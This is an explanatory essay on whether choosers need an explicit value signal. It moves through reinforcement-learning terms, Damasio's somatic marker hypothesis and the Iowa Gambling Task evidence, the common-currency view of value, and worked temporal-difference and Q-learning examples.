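# Do learned decision systems need an explicit value component to rank options?

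## What it means for a system to assign value

Theories of choice in economics, neuroscience and machine learning often describe a decision-maker as attaching a value to each possible action, then taking the action with the highest value. It is an open question whether a decision-maker has to work this way. Some computer programs learn to choose well without storing a value for any option. But some people with brain injuries still choose badly even though they reason well about their options.

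In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, recalled reading about a man who had lost all emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man stayed articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever did not name him, but the story resembles that of Elliot, a patient of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Patel asked what the machine-learning counterpart of emotion would be. "It should be some kind of a value function thing," Sutskever answered, though he doubted that a great analogy existed, since value functions did not play a prominent role in what people were then building. Later in the interview, he said that whatever you can do with a value function you can also do without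 one, "just more slowly".

These remarks raise two questions. One is whether a system needs value to choose at all, and the story of the socks suggests it does. The other is whether value only speeds up learning, in which case a system with enough time and data could do without it. Both are hard to answer as they stand because economists, neuroscientists and engineers use the word "value" for different things.

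### The basic terms, on a drive home

Suppose a driver can go home from work over the bridge or along the ring road. These routes are the driver's *options*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each option in each situation, such as "in dry weather take the bridge nine times in ten; in rain always take the ring road". The driver can get home by following this policy, even though it does not include a measure of how good either route is.

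The next two terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. *Reward* is a number that the system receives after acting, and training tries to increase it. Suppose the driver loses one point for each minute on the road, so a 20-minute trip gives a reward of −20. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect, either from a situation or from an action taken in it. Suppose the bridge takes 20 minutes on four evenings out of five and 50 minutes on the fifth, when it jams. The bridge then averages 26 minutes, while the ring road always takes 30. After enough trips, the driver's estimates at the junction should settle near −26 for the turn to the bridge and −30 for the turn to the ring road.

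The value of being at the junction depends on the policy. It is −26 for a driver who always takes the bridge and −28 for one who tosses a coin. The option with the lower immediate reward can also have the higher value. If the bridge charged a toll worth two points at its entrance, only the bridge would bring an immediate loss, but it would still be the better choice, at −28 in total.

In decision theory, *utility* is a number assigned to an option so that preferred options get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the simplest version. If a person can rank every pair in a finite set of options, and the rankings never run in a circle, then some set of numbers represents the ranking, and any other set in the same order represents it equally well. If a driver prefers the bridge to the alternative, utilities of 2 and 1 represent that preference,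 and so do 900 and −4. The size of the gap between the numbers is meaningful only with more information, usually the person's preferences among gambles.

So a utility and a learned value can look the same when written as numbers but mean different things. The driver's −26 is a forecast, and if roadworks start on the bridge, it will be wrong until the driver learns better. A utility of 2 means only that the driver ranks the bridge higher, which traffic can't make false.

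### Four meanings of having a value component

When a navigation program picks the route, someone who asks whether it has a value component could mean any of four things, listed here from least to most demanding.

| Meaning | What it requires | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| As-if value | Choices consistent enough for an observer to assign values to the options, whatever produces the choices | Watch enough choices |
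| Readable value signal | Internal activity from which an observer can predict value, whether or not the system uses it | Train a probe, a small model that reads a quantity from a network's internal activity |
| Causal value signal | Internal activity that tracks value and changes the choice when someone alters it | Alter the activity and see whether the choice changes |
| Separate value component | A distinct part whose job is to output value for other parts to use | Find the part and trace what the other parts take from it |

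A two-line program could choose a route by taking the ring road if it is raining and the bridge otherwise. Its choices are consistent, so an observer can write down utilities that fit them, one pair for wet evenings and another for dry ones, but the program contains no such numbers. Arbital's online reference entry *Utility function* makes the general point that an agent need not represent a utility function for its behaviour to be consistent with one. In the entry's example, an agent that values chocolate ice cream at 8 makes the same visible choices as one that values it at 8.1, so those choices cannot reveal which number an agent contains, or whether it contains one at all.

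Many economists are content with a model in which people choose "as if" they maximised utility. Walasek and Brown (2023) explain in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that such a model does not need utility to be a measurable mental state. Neuroscientists usually also want to know whether the model describes real steps in the brain. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) raise this question in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice* and stress that choices alone cannot settle it.

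A readable value signal should track the value of the options even when that value changes for a new reason, and it should carry more information than which option wins. The rain sensor in the two-line program does not meet this standard, although it predicts which route the program will favour. If roadworks add fifteen minutes to the bridge route on a dry evening, the bridge becomes the worse route, but the sensor reading stays the same.

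Suppose the program also estimates the minutes for each route from live traffic and displays them to the passenger. Anyone who inspects the program could then read off a value for each option, and these values would change with roadworks. But the two lines of code would still pick the route, and the estimates would have no effect on the choice. If someone changed the bridge estimate from 26 minutes to 90, the car would still drive over the bridge.

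A trained neural network can easily contain information it doesn't use, because training fills it with information that no one asked for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, urges caution about what one can conclude from the mere presence of information. One way to check whether a model uses a piece of information is to remove it and see whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this by removing the internal features that a probe relied on. Removing features that the model also used changed its output far more often than removing features that only the probe used.

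Probes can also miss activity that affects a network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects. Swapping some of their internal activity changed their answers, although probes could recover little about the count from that activity. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has no value signal.

A value signal could affect the choice if the program were replaced with a single large network that turns camera images and traffic reports into steering commands. Engineers might find a pattern of activity that rises when the bridge is quick and falls when it is slow. If artificially increasing that activity made the car head for the bridge, the pattern would be a causal value signal. But the same pattern might also govern how early the car changes lanes and how closely it follows the truck in front, so erasing it would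 spoil the driving as well as the choice of route. In that case, no part of the network would be dedicated to signaling value to the rest.

In a route-planning program with a separate value component, one module estimates the minutes for each of two routes, and a second module picks the route with the smaller number. The second module needs only those numbers, so an engineer could replace the first with one that estimates litres of fuel and leave the rest unchanged. Neuroeconomists, who study the brain processes behind economic choice, describe a similar design in their two-stage model, in which the brain first gives each option a single number and then compares only the numbers. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) criticize this strong claim, that some neurons or brain regions "serve the discrete purpose of encoding value". One can agree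 with them and still accept that brain activity tracks value, or even that it affects choice.

### Three jobs for value

It also matters what the value is for. The drive home has room for at least three jobs.

The first is *learning from outcomes*. Suppose the driver makes six turns, one of them a mistake, and arrives after 50 minutes. Sutskever described the plain way to train a system on such a problem. The system completes the whole task and receives one score at the end, which becomes the training signal for every action. The five harmless turns get the same poor score as the bad one, and it takes many more trips to tell them apart. A value function allows learning before the trip ends. A driver who expected 26 minutes and meets a queue at the bridge can revise the forecast immediately. The gap between what the driver expected and what happened is a *prediction error*, and it appears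 where things went wrong rather than at the end of the trip.

Sutskever's example was chess, where a player who loses a piece can tell before the game ends that the last move was bad. He also thought teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours because they sense from the start how badly they are doing. Engineers who train a policy with the help of a separate learned value function call that function a *critic*.

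*Choosing now* is a different job from learning. Engineers can train a route-picking policy with a critic, then delete the critic and let the policy choose routes on its own. The program had a separate value component during training but has none when it chooses a route. Anyone who asks which of the four meanings a system satisfies therefore has to specify the time and the job.

The remaining job is *adjusting when needs change*. Tonight the tank is almost empty, and the only petrol station is on the ring road. A policy trained to save minutes will still send the car over the bridge. A value function would not prevent this, because the stored −26 and −30 are totals of minutes and don't account for fuel. To change its choice without retraining, the system has to know what each route leads to (a petrol station, a toll, a queue) and rescore those outcomes by what it needs now. Living things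 face this problem constantly. The introduction to *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, an animal study, gives the example of water, which is worth most to someone who is thirsty.

The neuroscience review *Economic and social values in the brain* makes a related distinction between the value a person experiences on receiving a reward, the value a person anticipates while learning, and the value that guides a decision. It covers research on damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes.

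Sutskever's two remarks are consistent once learning and choosing are treated as separate uses of value. The man with the socks had presumably done most of his learning before the injury, and his ability to choose failed afterwards. "Just more slowly" refers to training. Value could be merely convenient for learning but necessary for choosing, or the reverse, and an analogy between emotions and value functions cannot settle which.

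### Three views

Damasio developed the first view from patients such as Elliot. On this view, a bodily state, or the brain's simulation of one, marks each option as good or bad, and reasoning without these marks does not lead to sound decisions. Edge's essay *Caring Machines* applies the idea to computers and states it most bluntly: "Making a decision requires emotion."

On the common-scale view, a chooser reduces the features of each option to one learned number so that it can compare unlike goods, such as food and rest. The view doesn't require the chooser to have a body or feelings. In a commentary on Piantadosi and Hayden's paper, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) defends a version of this view for the brain. He goes much further than saying that choosers act as if they assigned values, and holds that economic choices ultimately rest on value signals in the frontal lobes.

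On the direct-learning view, a system can learn what to do in each situation without storing a value for any option. The values that observers attribute to the system may describe its behaviour without helping to produce it.

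## The view that bodily feelings mark options as good or bad

At 35, a man known in the medical literature as EVR had an operation to remove a brain tumour. Until then he had been prudent and responsible at work and at home. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Eslinger and Damasio published the case in 1985, and Damasio retold it in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, where he calls the patient Elliot.

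Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that Elliot then became unreliable, disorganised and unemployed. He started an ill-advised business and went bankrupt. His long marriage ended, a hasty relationship with a disreputable partner did not last, and he had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function (the ability to plan and control one's behaviour).

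Other patients with the same damage also keep their intellect but make bad decisions. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, reports that they have a normal IQ, language, working memory and logic, can learn facts and skills, and have social knowledge that they can use in the laboratory. Yet they choose plans, friends and business partners that lose them money, standing and family ties. Damasio noticed that they lacked emotion in situations where one would expect it. Since nothing else seemed to explain the bad decisions, he reasoned that the loss of emotion played an important part in them.

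Damasio's group measured sweating as a sign of emotion while people looked at neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes sweated at the disturbing pictures. Patients with ventromedial damage did not, although a loud noise or a deep breath made them sweat normally. But the group had chosen ventromedial patients who also had a record of bad decisions, so the comparison can't show whether the missing response is linked to the bad decisions or only to the damage.

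Sutskever's recollection of a man without any emotion goes further than this evidence. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study in which patients with ventromedial damage reported normal feelings when experimenters put them in various moods, and generally reported more negative emotion than other people. Bechara and Damasio proposed in 2005 that the region matters for emotion about a possible event, such as losing money, but not for emotion about the event once it happens.

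### How a bodily state could mark an option

Suppose that an acquaintance invites a healthy man to invest in a restaurant, and that he once lost his savings in a similar deal. On Damasio's account, his brain goes through roughly these steps:

1. The offer brings back relevant facts, and he pictures a possible outcome, such as an empty bank account.
2. His ventromedial prefrontal cortex holds a learned link between outcomes of this kind and the emotion that came with them before. It stores only the link, because the brain can produce the emotion afresh.
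3. The link sets off that emotion through other regions, including the amygdala, and his heart, gut and muscles react.
4. The somatosensory cortices, which map the state of the body, register the reaction.
5. He now has the unpleasant bodily pattern and the picture of the empty account at the same time, and the pattern marks the picture as bad.

Damasio calls such a mark a *somatic marker*. If the man notices it, he has a gut feeling that works as an alarm. A pleasant marker would work as an incentive. An unnoticed marker can still bias his thinking, for instance by changing the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Either way, he can quickly reject some options and endorse others, leaving fewer to compare by reasoning about their advantages and disadvantages.

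The signal can arise with or without a change in the body. In what Damasio calls the *body loop*, the organs and muscles change and the brain senses the change. In the *as-if loop*, the brain skips the body and puts its body-mapping areas directly into the pattern that the change would have produced. Damasio thinks the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, and the as-if loop may now produce the signal more often.

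If Damasio is right, a somatic marker is a causal value signal, because it depends on how good or bad an outcome looks and people choose differently without it. But it doesn't have to rank every option. A marker can rule out the restaurant deal without helping someone choose between two sound investments, a comparison Damasio leaves to ordinary reasoning.

He also doesn't claim that people need markers to choose. When the markers are missing, he writes, options become "virtually equalized", and the person has to work through many pairs of options and outcomes by logic alone. This takes longer and may leave out past experience. This view is much weaker than the claim in Edge's essay that a decision requires emotion. It resembles Sutskever's "just more slowly", except that choosing is slower rather than learning.

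Damasio expects patients without markers to have trouble mainly in situations with an emotional history, which for most people means personal and social matters. *Descartes Error*, a set of reading notes on his book, records that Elliot also wasted time on trivia. The theory explains this less well than it explains his bankruptcy. Few people have ever suffered over a trivial choice such as which socks to wear, so a patient without markers should make it about as well as anyone else.

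### The Iowa Gambling Task

Elliot and patients like him did well on the usual laboratory tests, so Damasio's group needed a test that would detect their trouble. In 1994 Bechara and colleagues introduced the Iowa Gambling Task. The player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some cards also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this in advance. The payoffs below follow the card-by-card schedule reproduced in *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Lin, Chiu and colleagues, 2007).

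| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay more on each card but lose money in the long run. Even healthy people with superior memory and IQ could not give the net result for each deck when Damasio's group asked them to think aloud and keep track of the penalties. Damasio concluded that players have to sense which decks are risky.

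In the first comparison, 44 healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage played with the same decks. The healthy players tried all the decks, drifted towards C and D, and settled on them about halfway through. The patients kept playing mostly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. To test whether large immediate gains were luring the patients, the group built a version that put the penalties up front and made the rewards unpredictable. The patients still chose badly, which Damasio took as evidence that they were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad.

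The group then measured sweating during the game. Xu and Huang (2020) explain in *Electrophysiological Measurement of Emotion and Somatic State Affecting Ambiguity Decision* that the experimenter applies a small constant voltage between two points on the skin and records how well the skin conducts. Emotional arousal makes it conduct better. As the game went on, healthy players began to respond strongly in the few seconds before taking a card from a bad deck, with no comparable response before a good one. The patients showed no such anticipatory response, though they responded normally after losing money.

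These early studies were small (Xu and Huang list one with 12 healthy people and 7 patients), but the pattern is what Damasio's theory predicts. In a later experiment, from 1997, researchers stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew. Healthy players seemed to sweat when about to pick from bad decks, and to avoid those decks, before they could say which ones were bad. Some patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them anyway.

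This last finding is the best reason to take the theory seriously. A patient who wants to win and knows that a deck loses money, but picks it anyway, seems to lack something other than knowledge. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) argue that such patients lack an emotional signal that links what people know to what they do.

### Whether the sweating guides the choice

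An anticipatory skin response could help a player avoid a bad deck, or it could be a side effect of already expecting to lose. Damasio considered the second explanation in 1996 and thought it less plausible, partly because the sweating seemed to start so early.

Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, pooled the studies of healthy people. Across 15 studies with 1,147 participants, anticipatory skin responses correlated with performance at r = .22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in performance between people. Nearly all of these studies measured how much more a person responded before bad decks than before good ones, so people with a larger difference tended to play better. They found no sign of publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out negative ones), and estimated that it would take 247 unseen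 studies with null results to make the correlation statistically insignificant.

The theory also predicts that healthy people will respond more before bad decks than before good ones. Only eight studies, with 678 participants in total, allowed a test of this. The difference was in the predicted direction but small (r = .10), and this time there were signs of publication bias. Just 26 unpublished null results would make it statistically insignificant. The two studies with large effects (r = .73 and .77) had 12 participants each, while the largest study, with 445, found r = .09. Because the effect shrinks so much in bigger samples, it may be close to zero.

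The timing is also uncertain. Xu and Huang describe a study in which healthy players came to prefer the good decks well before their skin responses differed between the decks. In that study, at least, the difference in sweating came too late to have caused the preference. Simonovic and colleagues also note that people can learn to choose well without any anticipatory response.

Skin conductance is also hard to interpret because it measures arousal, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. In the original task, the bad decks also had more variable payoffs. In 2002, Tomb and colleagues rearranged the payoffs to make the good decks more variable. Players then responded more strongly before choosing the good decks, and chose them more often. Damasio's group replied that the response might reflect a negative marker in the original game and a positive marker in the new one. In *A reexamination of the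 evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) accept that this is possible, but point out that some other bodily signal would then have to distinguish good from bad, and that nobody had found one. By the standard set earlier, skin conductance is a poor value signal because an observer can't tell from a strong response whether the player is about to pick the best deck or the worst.

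Healthy players do not always avoid the bad decks either. Lin and colleagues gave 24 adults a version of the game with two copies of deck B and two of deck D. Over two rounds of 100 cards, they chose B as often as D. Only three of them made a profit in the first round and seven in the second, although by the end they had met the $1,250 penalty about eight times on average. Another 24 adults, who chose between A and C, soon learned to prefer C. Players seem to care more about how often a deck loses than about how much it loses in total. Many studies do not show this because they combine the results for A and B. If somatic markers were guiding these players, they did not reflect the decks' long-run value.

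### What players know about the decks

In 1997, Bechara and colleagues asked their players two broad questions: what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when they answer such questions, especially things they aren't sure of. Maia and McClelland repeated the experiment in 2004 with 40 students. Half answered the original questions. The other half rated each deck, estimated its average result, usual win, and the frequency and size of its losses, and named the deck they would choose if they could use only one for the rest of the game. Both groups answered after the first 20 cards and then after every ten.

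When Maia and McClelland asked the original questions, they got results like those of the original study. When they asked the detailed questions, most players could identify a good deck from the first round of questions. The researchers counted a deck as good if it was one of the two that had paid best for that player so far, because the $100 decks look better early in the game. Players who chose well nearly always gave estimates that would have justified the choice. If anything, players described the best strategy more reliably than they followed it.

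This removes the main reason for thinking that bodily feelings mark the better options before players consciously know which they are. But as Maia and McClelland acknowledge, it doesn't show that conscious knowledge drove the choices. Players could draw on the same memories for both their reports and their choices, and a separate emotional signal could still influence what they choose.

Bechara and colleagues replied that their theory had never depended on unconscious knowledge. It requires an emotional signal, whether or not the person is aware of it and whatever else the person knows. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, likewise describes a theory in which emotion comes before explicit knowledge and contributes to it. Bechara and colleagues also asked why, if knowing that a deck is bad makes people sweat, the patients who knew this did not sweat.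 Maia and McClelland answered that the damage may cut the paths that lead from knowledge to both action and bodily responses. The patients would then lose both the sweating and the good choices, even if neither causes the other.

They also suggested that the patients may have lost because they found it hard to abandon an early favourite. Deck B pays out on eight cards in a row before its first penalty, so a player has good reason to like it at the start. To test this explanation, Fellows and Farah kept the payoffs but reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. This is a problem for Damasio's theory, because patients without markers should have had trouble with the reordered decks too.

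Bechara and colleagues answered that abandoning a preferred option requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They added that patients leave a bad deck after a loss, much as healthy people do, but return to it sooner and more often. In their rejoinder, Maia and McClelland (2005) noted that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deep structure that helps select actions. Damage to the part of the striatum that receives these connections also makes it hard to give up a choice that is no longer rewarded. This direct connection could therefore enable people to give up such a choice without any bodily marker.

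Performance on the gambling task does depend to some extent on the ventromedial cortex. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study that mapped brain damage in 344 people and linked poor performance most strongly to damage in this region. They also cite evidence, which doesn't rely on gambling or sweat responses, that patients with such damage struggle to keep simple preferences consistent. So there is good evidence that the region helps people evaluate options, but much less that it does so through bodily states.

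### Players with reduced bodily feedback

A more direct test is to study the choices of people whose brains receive little feedback from their bodies. People with pure autonomic failure, a disease that begins in middle age, lose the nerves that control automatic bodily functions. Critchley, Mathias and Dolan (2001) explain in *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* that the disease prevents the body's automatic responses from arising at all. The brain can still send a signal to sweat, but the signal has no effect, so the brain has no bodily change to sense.

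Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, gave the Iowa Gambling Task to patients with this disease. The patients played as well as healthy people, and did as well at recognising emotion in faces, working out what other people think, and tests of social understanding. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, a result that Heims and colleagues thought needed confirmation.

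In *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, North and O'Carroll (2001) used a card game to test people with a complete injury at the sixth neck vertebra, who get much less feedback from the body through the spinal cord. The researchers expected these patients to take more risks, but the patients chose the same kinds of cards as healthy people and ended up with similar amounts of money.

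Neither study rules out a role for the body. The spinal patients could still receive signals through hormones and the vagus nerve, which runs from the internal organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. Pure autonomic failure affects automatic responses, but Damasio also counts muscle tension as part of a somatic state. A study that finds no difference may also have missed a small one. North and O'Carroll cite a contrary result from a 1998 conference abstract by Bechara and colleagues, who reported that people with damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord chose too many cards from the risky decks.

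Still, the autonomic patients are hard to reconcile with a theory that relies on the body loop. Heims and colleagues suggest that falling ill late in life may have protected them, because their social habits were already in place. That could explain why they behave normally with friends and family. It explains their performance on the gambling task less well, because they had no existing habits about the four decks. They had to learn which decks to avoid during the game, when a loss no longer produced the usual bodily response. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence reviewed the whole theory in 2006 and also found little causal evidence that bodily feedback drives people's choices.

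### The as-if loop, and what remains of the theory

The obvious reply is that these patients use the as-if loop. Their brains spent decades learning what a loss does to the body and can simulate the feeling without the bodily response. A new deck only has to become associated with losing money, which already triggers the simulated feeling.

Damasio had already given this reply five years before North and O'Carroll's study, and he expected something like their result. In a discussion printed with his 1996 paper, the psychologist Barry Everitt asked whether interfering with players' bodily responses would change how they gambled. Damasio answered that the brain bypasses the body in most circumstances, so changes in the body should have "relatively little impact". He thought the body mattered more during development and in unusual situations.

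This reply, however, makes the theory harder to test. If the brain usually bypasses the body, then the sweat on a player's hands is usually not part of the mechanism that guides the choice. It may be a sign that some brain region has produced an emotional response, but the player would choose the same way with dry hands. A strong correlation between skin measurements and choices therefore would not confirm the as-if loop, and normal play by patients with little or no bodily feedback does not refute it.

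The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls thinks the brain can value options without going through bodily states. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he calls Damasio's theory a weakened form of the James–Lange theory, a nineteenth-century proposal that an emotion is the perception of one's own bodily changes. In his account, the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes and overlaps with the ventromedial region, learns which sights and sounds predict a reward and computes how much that reward is worth. The anterior cingulate cortex then learns which action will obtain it. For Rolls, an emotion is the state that a reward or punishment produces, and it matters because it gives actions a goal. Bodily changes such as a racing heart may accompany the emotion, but the action doesn't depend on them.

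Rolls has two further reasons for leaving bodily responses out of the explanation. First, a signal that leaves the brain, changes the body and returns would be slow to use and noisy, when a direct connection to the striatum is available. Maia and McClelland take this argument from his earlier work. Second, damage to the human amygdala can impair automatic reactions such as freezing at a sound that predicts a shock, which researchers used for years to study emotion. Yet Rolls reports that such damage leaves most emotional behaviour and feeling almost unchanged.

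The engineering argument works against the body loop but not against the as-if loop, which never leaves the brain. Rolls and Damasio still differ there on where the value signal sits and what form it takes. Damasio holds that the brain has to mark an option by producing a pattern in the areas that map the body, whereas Rolls holds that the orbitofrontal cortex can pass value on directly. Studies of people with damage to the body-mapping areas but an intact ventromedial cortex could test the two views. These people should decide badly in personal matters if Damasio is right, and more or less normally if Rolls is. Brain imaging has not settled the matter. Simonovic and colleagues note that the insula, one of the body-mapping areas, is active during the gambling task, but that the imaging studies did not tie this activity to the loops Damasio proposed.

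Damasio also makes the test harder to run by allowing a marker to work covertly, through a change in dopamine release. In 2005 Bechara and colleagues still listed the exact nature of the signals as an open question. If a marker can be a learned signal that predicts a bad outcome, needs no bodily change, produces no feeling and acts through dopamine, it is very hard to distinguish from a learned value. The as-if loop reconciles the theory with the evidence on patients, but the more the theory relies on that loop, the less it depends on the body.

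The body may still matter for where values come from. Damasio suggests that markers evolved from older mechanisms that guide animals towards food and away from danger, and that people learn most of them through pain and pleasure. A patient with pure autonomic failure may dislike losing money partly because he lived for forty years in a body that reacted to losses. Those reactions would help explain how he learned what is bad, but to choose a deck he seems to need only the result of that learning, and nothing in the evidence so far shows that the result must be a feeling.

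## The view that options are compared on one scale of learned value

On the common-scale view, the mark on an option can be a number and need not be a bodily feeling. Supporters call the shared scale a *common currency*. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends this view for the human brain. He says the scale must rank the options and also represent how good they are, or how much better one is than another. He treats the view as a claim about mechanisms and says evidence could refute it. He also accepts that people sometimes choose in other ways, such as by following a fixed rule.

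### Why a single scale would be useful

Suppose a tired and hungry person has a free hour and could cook a meal or take a nap. A rule such as "eat first" would settle this choice, but the person also has to choose between a snack and a long sleep, or between a good meal far away and a poor one nearby. A separate rule for every combination would soon become unmanageable. If each option has a value, the person only has to compare the values. Sripada calls this the "How else?" argument, because critics would have to explain how else anyone could handle so many trade-offs.

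Part of the argument is that, when there are many options, storing a value for each takes less space than storing a verdict on each pair. A person with n options could store n values or n(n − 1)/2 verdicts, so 1,000 options need either 1,000 values or 499,500 verdicts. Values are also easier to update. If one of 1,000 foods turns out to be less nourishing than expected, only one value has to change, but up to 999 verdicts might. Adding another food requires one new value or 1,000 new verdicts.

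This count is weaker support than it seems, because a ranked list of 1,000 options also has only 1,000 entries and shows which option in any pair ranks higher. Adding a new option takes only about ten comparisons, first with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on.

A ranking is not enough when the choice depends on *how much* better one option is than another. Suppose someone prefers a beach holiday to a mountain holiday, and a mountain holiday to staying at home. Their ranking doesn't determine whether they would choose the mountain holiday for certain or a coin toss between the beach and home. If the beach, mountains and home are worth 10, 7 and 0, the coin toss is worth 5 on average, so the mountain holiday is better. If they are worth 10, 3 and 0, the ranking is the same but the coin toss is better. Gambles and bundles of several goods are a stronger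 reason for a scale with magnitudes than storage is.

Even so, a single number leaves out information that the chooser needs. A review of brain research, *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, argues that rewards must be on a common scale but must not be converted into a general currency. An animal can't tell from a value of 6 whether to open its mouth or move towards a warm place, so it also has to represent which reward is on offer. This is compatible with the common-scale view as long as the value is added to the description of the option and doesn't replace it.

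Walasek and Brown reject the single scale. They propose that people can compare options only with respect to a "covering value", which may reflect their goals, motivations or current state. A meal might be better than a nap with respect to hunger and worse with respect to tiredness, with no universal scale to combine the two. Sripada can accept that value depends on a person's state. On his account, for example, people can value a certain level of hydration most, and value having more or less water than that less highly. The two sides still disagree about whether hunger and tiredness eventually contribute to one total.

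### How a system learns values from reward

The "How else?" argument doesn't explain where the values come from. Reinforcement learning offers an explanation that requires neither a body nor feelings. In the approach that Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, present, a system tries to obtain a large *return*, which is the total of its future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

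G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and so on. The *discount rate* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return if it comes next, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and 0.81 if two steps later.

The two kinds of value function introduced earlier are both average returns:

V(s) = E(G | s)

Q(s, a) = E(G | s, a)

The letter s stands for a situation, or *state*, and a for an action. E means the average over everything that might happen, and the vertical bar means "given". So V(s) is the average return for a system that starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the average return if it first takes action a, whether or not that action fits the policy, and then follows the policy. If a system receives rewards for both food and rest, its values add them together, which puts every action on the same scale.

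A system could estimate these values by waiting until each attempt, or *episode*, is over and averaging the returns. A faster method uses the fact that the values of neighbouring states are related:

V(s) = E(r + γV(s′) | s)

This is the *Bellman equation*, where r is the reward for the next step and s′ is the state that the step leads to. The value of a state is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If a system's estimates don't satisfy the equation, at least one of them is wrong.

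*Temporal-difference learning* uses this to correct an estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the old estimate, V(s), and a better-informed one that includes the reward the system has just received. Some neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine carry this kind of error. The *learning rate* α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves; a rate of 0.5 closes half the gap.

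Suppose a system moves from a start state to a corridor and then to an exit, where it receives a reward of 1. There are no other rewards. The discount rate is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all values begin at 0.

In the first episode, the system learns nothing from its first step, because it receives no reward and the corridor still has a value of 0. The second step brings a reward of 1, so the corridor's value moves halfway from 0 to 1, reaching 0.5. In the second episode, the first step leads to a corridor now worth 0.5, so the better-informed estimate for the start is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The start's value moves halfway from 0 to that estimate, reaching 0.225. The corridor's value then moves halfway from 0.5 to 1, reaching 0.75.

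| Episodes completed | Value of the corridor | Value of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.619 |
| In the limit | 1 | 0.9 |

The system never receives a reward when it leaves the start, but the start becomes valuable because it leads to the corridor. Sutton and Barto describe this as learning "a guess from a guess".

An example shows why temporal-difference learning can be better than averaging returns. Suppose there are eight episodes, with no discounting. One begins in state A, moves to state B without a reward, and ends with a reward of 0. The other seven begin in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. The estimated value of B is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. Averaging gives A a value of 0, because its only return was 0. Temporal-difference learning, repeated on the same eight episodes until the estimates settle,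 gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B. This is the better forecast if what happens after B does not depend on how the system got there.

### Choosing by value, or only learning from it

Suppose that the system can either enter the corridor or take an immediate reward of 0.6, which ends the episode. Once it has learned accurate values, it enters the corridor, because doing so is worth 0.9. With a discount rate of 0.5, entering the corridor would be worth only 0.5, and the system would take the immediate reward.

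*Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, makes choices in this way. It learns a value for each action in each state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The only new part is "max Q(s′, a′)", which is the value of the best action in the next state. Because Q-learning always uses this value, it can estimate the value of ideal behaviour even while the system behaves differently. To act on what it has learned, the system picks the action with the highest Q. If an engineer changed the 0.9 to 0.5, the system would take the immediate reward. By the definitions in the first section, Q is both a causal value signal and a separate value component.

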